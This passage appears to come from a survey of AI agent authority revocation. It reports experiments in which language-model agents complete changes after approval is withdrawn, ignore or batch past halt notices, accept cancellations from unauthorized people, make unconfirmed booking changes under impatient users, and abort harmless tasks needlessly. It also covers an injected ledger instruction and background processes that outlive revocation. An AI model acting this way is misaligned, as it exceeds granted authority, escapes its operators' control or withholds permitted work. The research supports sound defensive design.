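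Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate with a simpler program that performed the same checks and used the same reservations. CommitGate's median time for its first check was longer by an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds. This difference therefore measures the time added by CommitGate's signed claims and selection code, not the time that reservations would add to a system that had none. The complete process, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

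### One approval and two payments

An agent can also exceed an approval by acting on it twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* gives the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again, receives a fresh token and sends another $500. The user has now paid $1,000, even though the agent used each token only once and nobody withdrew the approval.

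Agents often make such repeat requests. In the paper's 10,152 simulated runs with three families of models, the result of an action was uncertain, and the agents proposed an equivalent action 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout.

CapLease, the paper's system, prevents the second payment with a durable ledger in which each use of an approval goes through three stages:

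1. **Issued.** The ledger records that the approval allows this transfer once. A repeated request gets the same record back.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the transfer, the ledger marks the use as started and assigns it a fixed key. If two workers try at the same time, only one succeeds.
3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger marks the use as complete.

If the agent crashes after the second stage, it tries again with the same key. The bank must recognise the key and return the earlier result instead of sending the money again. If the bank doesn't do this, CapLease can limit how often an agent starts the transfer but can't guarantee that the money moves only once.

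A user who withdraws approval can prevent the transfer from starting only if the withdrawal reaches the ledger before the second stage. After that, the transfer can go ahead, even if a crash delays it. The researchers tested 28,200 races between a withdrawal and a transfer, half with CapLease and half with a version that kept the approval on a server, and found no violations in either. The three stages took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

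CapLease and CommitGate solve different parts of the problem. CapLease ties an approval to an action and a number of uses, but its record does not include the version of the ticket or file being changed, so an approval to close ticket 42 could apparently still work after someone had edited the ticket. CommitGate checks the version but does not normally use up the original approval. Each reservation works once, but an agent might get a second one under the same approval. If the first write changed the ticket's version, the second request would fail anyway. A payment approval may not depend on any version number, so the policy would have to specify that the approval works only once.

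### Facts the policy leaves out

Both designs depend on people describing each action correctly. If a deployment is safe only while a backup exists, and the policy doesn't list the backup as a premise, CommitGate will allow the deployment even after someone deletes the backup. Santos-Grueiro gives a formal example in which an incomplete policy permits a forbidden change even though the check and the write happen together. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* reports that 9,302 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action when the researchers labelled tools that change things as read-only, compared with none when the labels were right.

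As with PORTICO, the check covers only changes made through it, so an agent with an administrator's password for the ticket database could still close ticket 42.

The evidence for commit-time authorization comes mainly from one author's preprint, which used services and policies that the author designed. According to Santos-Grueiro, W. Shu built a separate version of the design for a September 2026 paper and found that 44.5% of the actions it committed were invalid, compared with none for CONTINUITY, on attacks made for CONTINUITY. Santos-Grueiro replies that Shu's version used a different policy and a different final check, and that the attacks also tested properties that commit-time authorization is not meant to protect. These differences may explain the result, but they also mean that nobody outside the project has yet confirmed how well the original works.

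## Whether language models stop when their authority is withdrawn

A check at the commit point blocks an unapproved action whether or not the agent has been told that its approval was withdrawn. A simpler alternative would be to notify the agent and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this in the preprint that proposed commit-time authorization. The stronger models nearly always stopped when the notice arrived in time. But a notice works only if it arrives before the agent sends its request and the agent then follows it, so it can't replace disabling the handle.

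### Approvals that change while the agent works

The main study used 18 tasks in which an agent makes lasting changes to small local services. In each task, the agent reads the current state, prepares a change and writes it. Its instructions allow the change only while the approval is still in force and the conditions under which the approver gave it still hold.

The authority for the change ended when the first preparation or write returned. In some runs, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the agent's branch of the workflow. In others, a fact behind the approval changed, such as a version number. The agent either received no signal, received a factual notice with the result of its preparation, or had a status tool it could call at any time. Each task ran with two different changes, giving 36 runs per model for each arrangement. The services did not check authority in these runs,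 so only the agent could prevent an unauthorized change.

The table counts runs in which the agent finished the task through a change that was no longer authorized. The last column counts the runs with a status tool in which the agent used that tool after the change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
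| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused many of its requests under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless work. The API refused every run of three tasks and no runs of six others, so the remaining runs are not a random sample.

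Most of the results in the first column don't reflect the models' judgment. In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the agent's branch, and none of the agent's tools could reveal this. Any agent that finished the task in those runs therefore did so without authority. These runs account for 17 of GPT's 25 unauthorized completions and 21 of Sonnet's 30.

In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by reading or waiting again before it wrote. GPT went ahead in 8 of these, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable went ahead in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered. These failures do reflect the agents' behaviour, since the agents relied on what they had read earlier.

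A notice nearly eliminated unauthorized completions for GPT, Sonnet and Fable, but the samples are small. Even Sonnet's result of 0 unauthorized completions in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, and that estimate treats the runs as independent, although they share 18 tasks. The prompt also stated the rule explicitly, which many real prompts may not do.

In 12 of the 15 failures that make Qwen seem to respond worst to notices, it had sent the write in the same message as the preparation. The notice came back with the result of the preparation, after the write had been sent. To separate this problem from disobedience, Santos-Grueiro compared matched silent and notice runs in which the notice arrived before any write. With the notice, Qwen's unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3 in 22 pairs, and Gemma's fell from 32 to 8 in 32 pairs. On this evidence, Gemma was more likely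 than Qwen to carry on after receiving a notice.

Batching may be less of a problem with stronger models. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which tests the stop controls in agent frameworks, reports that frontier models mostly make consequential calls one at a time on realistic tasks. But in the LangChain test where a person had approved two edits to one ticket, all five models sent both in a single message. Even an agent that makes one call at a time and obeys every notice will still act if the approver withdraws approval just after it sends the request.

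The status tool helped much less than the notice, because most agents rarely used it. GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs and almost eliminated its unauthorized completions. Sonnet never went ahead after a notice, but it used the tool in only a third of its runs and made 22 unauthorized changes. Operators should therefore notify agents of a withdrawal instead of relying on them to check.

### Agents that stop when nothing is wrong

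An agent that refused every request would also have no unauthorized completions. In the service study, GPT and Sonnet each completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, so they were not refusing everything. Gemma completed 70 and Qwen 55.

A second study by Santos-Grueiro gave a different result. It used 54 synthetic tasks, each in one clean version and four versions in which a fact the approval relied on was no longer valid. Just before the final decision, the model received the result of a validity check. It then had to commit or abort without checking again.

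| Model | Went ahead despite a warning | Went ahead when nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

GPT aborted every harmless task, saying it needed to check again, which the study did not allow. Its low count in the first column therefore doesn't show that it could tell valid from invalid approvals. Qwen went ahead almost regardless of the warning. Gemma never went ahead after a warning here but often did after a notice in the service study, so a model's response to one kind of message may not predict its response to another.

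### Task scores that ignore authorization

Developers often compare agents by how many test tasks they complete, but these scores can count an unauthorized action as a success. Santos-Grueiro used three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test set: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. Santos-Grueiro kept the original tools and official scorer, and added an approval for acting on the customer's account and a tool for checking that approval. The owner could revoke the approval.

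In one condition, the owner revoked the approval immediately before the agent's first change. GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma each made the change in all three tasks, and Qwen made it in one. The scorer gave full credit every time. The revocation came too late for the agents to react, so these runs test the scorer and not the models. The scorer compares the shop's final database with the expected one. The approval record is stored elsewhere, so the database looks the same whether or not the agent still had permission.

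In another condition, the approval ended when the agent first checked its status, and the reply showed that it had ended. None of the models that checked went on to make the change. The scorer marked all of these runs as failures because the database did not contain the expected change. A developer who used this score to choose between agents would favour one that ignored revocations.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, found the same blind spot in τ-bench's airline tasks, though there the customer had never consented. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. In Sikaroudi's test, simulated customers refused to say yes when first asked and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs and GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still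 received full credit.

Haiku never broke the rule in the 50 tasks with cooperative customers. Agents that follow a prompt's rule in ordinary tests may therefore still break it when a user is impatient. When Sikaroudi withheld the tools for making changes until the customer said yes, neither model could make an unconfirmed change, and task success did not change significantly.

### Publishing a fix after losing approval

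Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks were longer. An agent had to fix an old bug in Requests, a Python library, then test the fix and publish it to production. Its instructions included a command for checking approval. If it lost approval for production, it was supposed to publish to staging, a separate destination with its own approval. GPT, Sonnet and Fable each did two such tasks twice under each condition, making 12 runs per condition.

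| Condition | Published to production | Published only to staging | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval kept, service checks it | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval revoked silently, service doesn't check it | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval revoked silently, service checks it | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Approval revoked visibly, service checks it | 0 | 12 | 0 |

In the silent runs, the revocation came after the agent had read its approval. The agent could have discovered the revocation with the status command, but none of the three models used the command before first trying to publish. All the published code passed the tests, including the 12 unauthorized releases, so a developer looking only at test results would not have noticed the problem.

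The service's refusal stopped the release and showed the agents that something had changed. They then mostly used staging, as their instructions told them to, so the runs don't show what an agent would try if it had to find its own alternative. Gemma and Qwen published anything in only 2 of their 32 runs and often failed even when the approval was intact, so their results are weak evidence about revocation.

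Refusals also helped in the service tasks. Each model had 42 runs with a protected service in which it could regain authority, for example by getting a new approval condition confirmed or correcting the target of its request. GPT finished with authority in 30 of these, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's other 13 runs ended because its provider refused to answer. A capable agent can therefore still complete the task when a service blocks an unauthorized change.

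### Messages that agents ignore or accept from the wrong person

Few other experiments cover this question. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found that only 72 deal with an agent's authority at all. The experiment closest to Santos-Grueiro's, in Munirathinam's *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), found much worse compliance. Munirathinam told agents to halt partway through a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and load.

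The OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the halt notice when it appeared in command output. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the check, running about 2.5 more commands on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice appeared in command output.

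In a further test with simulated tools, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs, but five other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20. A harness that ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt appeared stopped all 120 runs, as designed.

Several differences could explain why agents followed Santos-Grueiro's notices more often. Most of Munirathinam's models are older. His agents were doing a harmless, read-only task, while Santos-Grueiro's were about to make lasting changes under a prompt that required a valid approval. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Ignoring a halt message may also be partly sensible, because attackers can plant instructions in tool output and could stop any agent that obeyed every such message.

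Stronger models may instead accept changes from people with no right to make them. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests agents that have made a promise to someone in a group chat. In one model family, the 9-billion-parameter version carried on after 69% of cancellations by the person it had promised. The 27-billion-parameter version always stopped when that person cancelled, but it also dropped the promise 64% of the time when someone without the right to cancel it asked it to, compared with 18% for the smaller version.

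Without a policy on who could decide, the models also followed a colleague's instruction to go ahead after a valid cancellation in 67% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. So if a manager withdraws permission by message, a coworker's later message might restore it in the agent's view. If the manager disables the handle instead, the coworker's message can't make it work again.

An agent that runs for weeks may also have to remember that its authority was withdrawn. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for agents, some of which keep outdated facts but mark them as invalid. They loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement. No system enforced the revocation by default, and the old policy could rank above the new one in the retrieved results and lead the agent to take the unsafe action. A revocation notice in an agent's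 memory is therefore not enough if the memory also returns the old permission.

### Working out what a revocation leaves in force

Even an agent that reads a genuine notice may not know whether the notice affects its own access. Suppose an organization revokes the access of a supervising agent that had delegated access to a second agent. The second agent loses its access if it came only from the supervisor, but keeps it if the organization had also granted it access directly. Before the revocation, each agent can do the same things in both cases.

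In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built pairs of cases like these, in which the same revocation should lead to opposite answers. A model scored a point only if it answered both cases in a pair correctly. Given a short extract of past events, four open-weight models scored between 0 and 2 out of 16. Given a trusted statement of whether the requested action was currently allowed, they scored 15 or 16.

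GPT-5.6 scored 30 out of 32 when it had the full history, which suggests that models can reason about delegation. It scored 0 out of 32 with the extract, which was identical for both cases in every pair, so the model couldn't tell them apart. A notice is more useful to an agent if it states what the agent may do now, rather than only naming the revoked grant.

Choi and colleagues found that two models did worse when they had to maintain the record of grants themselves. The models updated a limited memory as grants and revocations arrived, then answered questions about access after a further revocation. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma 4 got 61. With an exact record of the grants, Qwen3.6 got 94 right and Gemma 4 got 88.

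Choi and colleagues also compared advice with enforcement. In one set of 128 runs, the system carried out whatever Qwen3.6 decided, and in another, a gate checked each decision against the true record. The model attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. The system carried out all eight when there was no gate, and the gate blocked all eight in the other set. The gate did not improve the model's judgment of its permissions, and the model answered no pair correctly in either set.

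## Data, running processes and scheduled work that outlast revocation

Suppose the release agent finds a database password in the settings file at 10:00. It copies the password into its notes, starts a development server in the background and schedules an hourly check of the log. At 10:05 the operator withdraws all the agent's permissions and disables every handle it holds. The password is still in the model's context and in the notes, the server is still running, and the hourly check is still scheduled.

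### What the agent has already read

Changing a password makes every copy of it useless, but a customer's medical record can't be invalidated that way, so the operator would have to find and delete each copy. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an article by a seller of compliance software, adds that cached results and database entries may hold customer data, some of which the company using the agent has to keep for audits.

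Another approach is to restrict what an agent can do after it reads something sensitive. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in August 2026, calls this a Trust Ratchet. The agent's permissions can only shrink during a task, and a policy lists in advance which reads are protected and which permissions the agent loses after each one.

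Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night:

1. The agent starts with permission to fetch the report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team.
2. It requests the report. The harness receives the report but doesn't yet show it to the model.
3. The harness removes access to the processor and its support desk. It stops old work, the network closes affected connections, and every component that enforces the policy confirms the change.
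4. The harness releases the report to the model, and the agent reads the ledgers.
5. One ledger contains an attacker's instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses.

The agent can still post its summary, but only as numbers and a status in a fixed format, with no free text. If any component fails to confirm the change in step 3, the model never gets the report.

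Nobody can lift the restriction during the task, not even someone with authority over the agent. Work that needs a removed permission has to start as a new task. If the protected data goes into that task, the restriction applies there too, unless an authorized step lowers the data's classification. The harness checks any saved memory before a task begins, and if it can't classify the contents, the task starts restricted or doesn't start. An agent therefore can't escape the restriction by writing the data into its notes and reading them in the next session.

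Silverlock describes an architecture and reports no measurements. It acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, an output format that allows too much, or a route that the harness and network don't monitor. It also does not solve the problem of agents shared between users. If an agent answers Alice's question using revenue data that only she may see, then reuses the stored answer for Bob, Bob receives the data without having had access to the source.

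### Tests of limits based on past reads

Researchers call this approach information-flow control. Anything made from labelled data gets a label at least as strict, as in ADEPT, the early system that Saltzer and Schroeder described. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent system built at Microsoft that checks these labels before each consequential tool call. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, one of the test sets used for AgentCap. The result supports limiting an agent by what it has read, but the test does not involve revoking a permission.

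FIDES can also keep data out of the model's context. It stores a tool's result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. If the model needs a fact from the data, a second model without tools can extract it in a fixed format. With policies enforced, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Costa and colleagues hide data to avoid restricting the agent's later actions, but the method could also help with revocation, because a harness can delete a variable but can't selectively remove a fact from a conversation the model has already summarised and discussed.

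Labels can also follow the copies that an agent writes. In *Tether* (2026), reading a file adds its label to the label of the agent's context, T. When the agent writes to a resource r, the resource's label σ(r) changes to

σ(r) ⊔ T

where ⊔ gives a label at least as strict as both. If the agent reads the secret settings file and then writes a shopping list, the list becomes secret too. The rule catches copies of the password, but it also restricts harmless files.

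This spread of strict labels is called *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured it as

number of tool calls with a strict label ÷ total number of tool calls.

For example, if an agent working alone makes ten calls and reads a secret file in the second, the result is 9/10. If it reads the file in the last call, the result is 1/10.

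Gregory and colleagues simulated groups of agents on thousands of abstract tasks, without running any language models. Labels spread further when agents relayed messages through other agents, because every agent that handled a secret message became restricted. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of restricted calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication. Using more agents reduced the spread, but linking every pair directly takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, all of which someone has to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread.

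No arrangement eliminated the problem. The simulation assumes the strictest handling, in which labels never drop and every message carries the sender's full label. It also counts restricted calls, many of which a policy might still allow. The figures therefore measure how far restrictions spread, not how many tasks would fail.

An agent can avoid some restrictions by changing the order of its actions. *Conflux* (2026) proposes planning the work so that the agent takes a sensitive action before it reads an untrusted document, or reads the document in an isolated branch. Other designs allow labels to drop in specific circumstances. For coding agents, *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) allows a session's label to change from sensitive to public only through a fixed program that removes secrets or an explicit waiver. Cleaning up suspicious text doesn't change that label.

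A more precise system would restrict only the actions that use the protected data, but those actions are hard to identify. According to *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), older tracking methods follow values through a program's memory, but a language model may rewrite or summarise what it read. The data may also influence a decision without appearing in the result, as when an agent runs a tool because an email contained the word "urgent". The paper's system, NeuroTaint, looks for such influences in records of past runs, so it can detect a leak only after it has happened.

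FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), checks what the agent is about to write or share. It tracks which protected records the agent has read, and a separate language model compares them with the proposed message. In one example, it blocked an agent from putting a client's diagnosis on a shared page, and the agent wrote a general description instead. This restricts the agent much less than labelling the whole session, but the protection depends on the second model detecting the diagnosis however the agent words it.

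### Commands that are already running

Checks on tool calls, like PORTICO's, don't affect a background command once it has started. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists two events that automatically end a background command in Claude Code, which are Claude Code exiting and the command's output exceeding 5 GB. Anthropic does not say that changing a permission rule stops commands already running. If a user denies the shell tool at 10:05, the agent can't run another shell command, but a server it started at 10:00 apparently keeps running.

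Denying every tool may make this worse, because it also removes Claude Code's "Stop Task" tool, which the agent would presumably need to shut down the server. The user would then have to stop the server directly or exit Claude Code.

Docker's agent software also decides whether to allow a background job before the job starts. The software classifies the command as safe, destructive or unknown, according to Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, and the session's safety mode determines whether to run it, ask the user or refuse. Once started, the job has the same access as the agent's process. Docker advises users to stop servers and file watchers they no longer need.

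Claude Code sessions running in the background continue after the user closes the screen that lists them, according to Anthropic. To stop a background command, an operator has to end the session it belongs to, since disconnecting from the session isn't enough.

Silverlock's proposal covers running work. When a protected read triggers new restrictions, the harness either cancels work already running or lets it finish before releasing the data. Letting it finish avoids leaving files half-written, but a two-hour build could delay the data by two hours. If the change in restrictions times out first, the harness withholds the data.

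### How Android handles a revoked permission

When a user revokes an app's permission in Android's settings, Android ends the app's process. CommonsWare's *SecurityExceptions, Runtime Permissions, and "Reset app preferences"* (2015), a post by an independent Android developer, explains that this forces the app to check its permissions again when its code next runs. Ending the process also closes the app's open files and connections and clears its memory, so the app can't keep using what it had obtained there. Anything it saved to storage remains.

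Any work that the app hadn't saved is lost. Users rarely noticed this at first, because opening the settings sent the app to the background, where Android sometimes ends processes anyway to free memory. CommonsWare's *Multi-Window and Permission Revocation* (2016) raised the case of an app that is still visible when the user revokes its permission. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, Google's official guide, advises developers to keep the rest of the app usable, if necessary by disabling the feature that needed the permission.

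Ending a coding agent's commands could do more damage than ending an Android app. Android developers have to expect that the system may end their app, but a package installation or database update that stops halfway can leave a project broken. A harness could reduce the damage by ending only the commands that relied on the withdrawn permission, but it would need to record which permissions each command used when it started.

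Ending a process doesn't necessarily cancel work it scheduled. In 2020, developers found that alarms and scheduled jobs sometimes disappeared when an Android app's one-time permission expired. Google traced this to Android Studio, the program developers use to build and test apps. CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Problem Really an Android Studio Problem* (2020) confirmed that the alarms and jobs survived when the developer installed the app without Android Studio. Android still ended the app's process, as it normally does after a revocation.

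### Scheduled tasks

A scheduled task in a Claude Code session is a prompt that the software sends to the agent at a set time. To act on the prompt, the agent has to make new tool calls, which the session's current rules can block. If the user has denied the agent the shell tool, an hourly log check still starts, but it can't run a shell command. A scheduled task is therefore easier to restrict than a background command, even though it may last longer.

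A scheduled task in Claude Code stays on the schedule until the user cancels it or it expires. According to Anthropic, a recurring task runs one last time seven days after it is created, then deletes itself. A separate setting turns off the scheduler and stops all the session's tasks. Exiting Claude Code isn't enough to cancel them, because resuming the session restores most unexpired tasks, although it doesn't restart background commands.

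Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's desktop app start a new session each time they run and have their own permissions. When a user chooses "always allow" during a run, the app saves the approval for future runs of that task. Anthropic explains that the user can revoke the approval on the task's page, but a user who has changed the rules in another session might not think to look there. If the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, the app may start the task as soon as the computer wakes. Deleting a task leaves its instructions in a file on disk.

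Shutting down the user's computer does not stop tasks in Anthropic's cloud from running. In April 2026, Anthropic said these tasks ran without permission prompts and used connections to outside services that the user had set up for each task.

### Retiring an agent

When a company retires an agent, it has to find all the data, running processes and scheduled work the agent leaves behind. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks improper offboarding as the top risk for non-human identities such as service accounts, according to Help Net Security. NHIMG, an industry group focused on these identities, writes that there is no universal standard yet for coordinating the process. It warns that a disabled agent can still receive queued messages or scheduled jobs unless someone also removes whatever triggers them.

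NHIMG suggests roughly this order:

1. Stop the agent from obtaining new credentials.
2. Revoke its existing secrets, certificates and refresh tokens.
3. Disable its tools, plugins and webhooks, which are addresses that other services use to notify it of events.
4. End its open sessions.

Blocking new credentials first makes sense, because otherwise the agent could replace each token as the operator revoked it. The list may still miss credentials that the agent created for something else. For example, revoking the agent's own tokens may not disable an access key it made for a nightly backup. Revoking a token can also affect more than the agent. Help Net Security describes an agent that shares a token with two other automations, so nobody can tell which permissions belong to the agent, and revoking the token would break the other two.

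Help Net Security proposes recording when the company disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the disabling, something is still running. This check works only if the services involved log which identity made each request, and it would miss actions taken with a separate key.

Stopping all of an agent's work can also cause harm. In one of the article's examples, an agent keeps a customer record up to date, and another system uses that record every Monday to prepare renewal quotes. After the company deletes the agent, the other system sends a quote based on old information. Someone has to take over work that other systems rely on before the agent loses its access.

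Okta's *AI agent lifecycle management*, a vendor's checklist, also calls for archiving or securely deleting the agent's data. Deleting everything could make past decisions impossible to explain. In an example from Help Net Security, a company faces a legal challenge over a loan decision two years after replacing the agent that helped make it. To explain the decision, the company needs to know which model, instructions, data and policy the agent used at the time. It can keep those records after revoking the agent's access.

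### Undoing completed actions

Revocation can't undo an action that has already taken effect. The operator can discard a half-written draft, but a completed payment needs a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the first, such as a refund. Sometimes only a partial remedy exists. If the agent emailed a customer's data to the wrong person, the company can ask the recipient to delete it but can't make them forget what they have read. *Conflux* counts irreversible effects against a plan when comparing it with others.

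A compensating action needs its own permission. Suppose the agent pays the wrong supplier at 10:00, and the operator withdraws its access to the payment service at 10:05. The agent can no longer request a refund. Restoring its full access would also let it make further payments, so the operator could instead request the refund personally or grant a permission that covers only that refund. Under Silverlock's model, if the ratchet had removed the agent's access to payments, the refund would have to be authorized as a new task.
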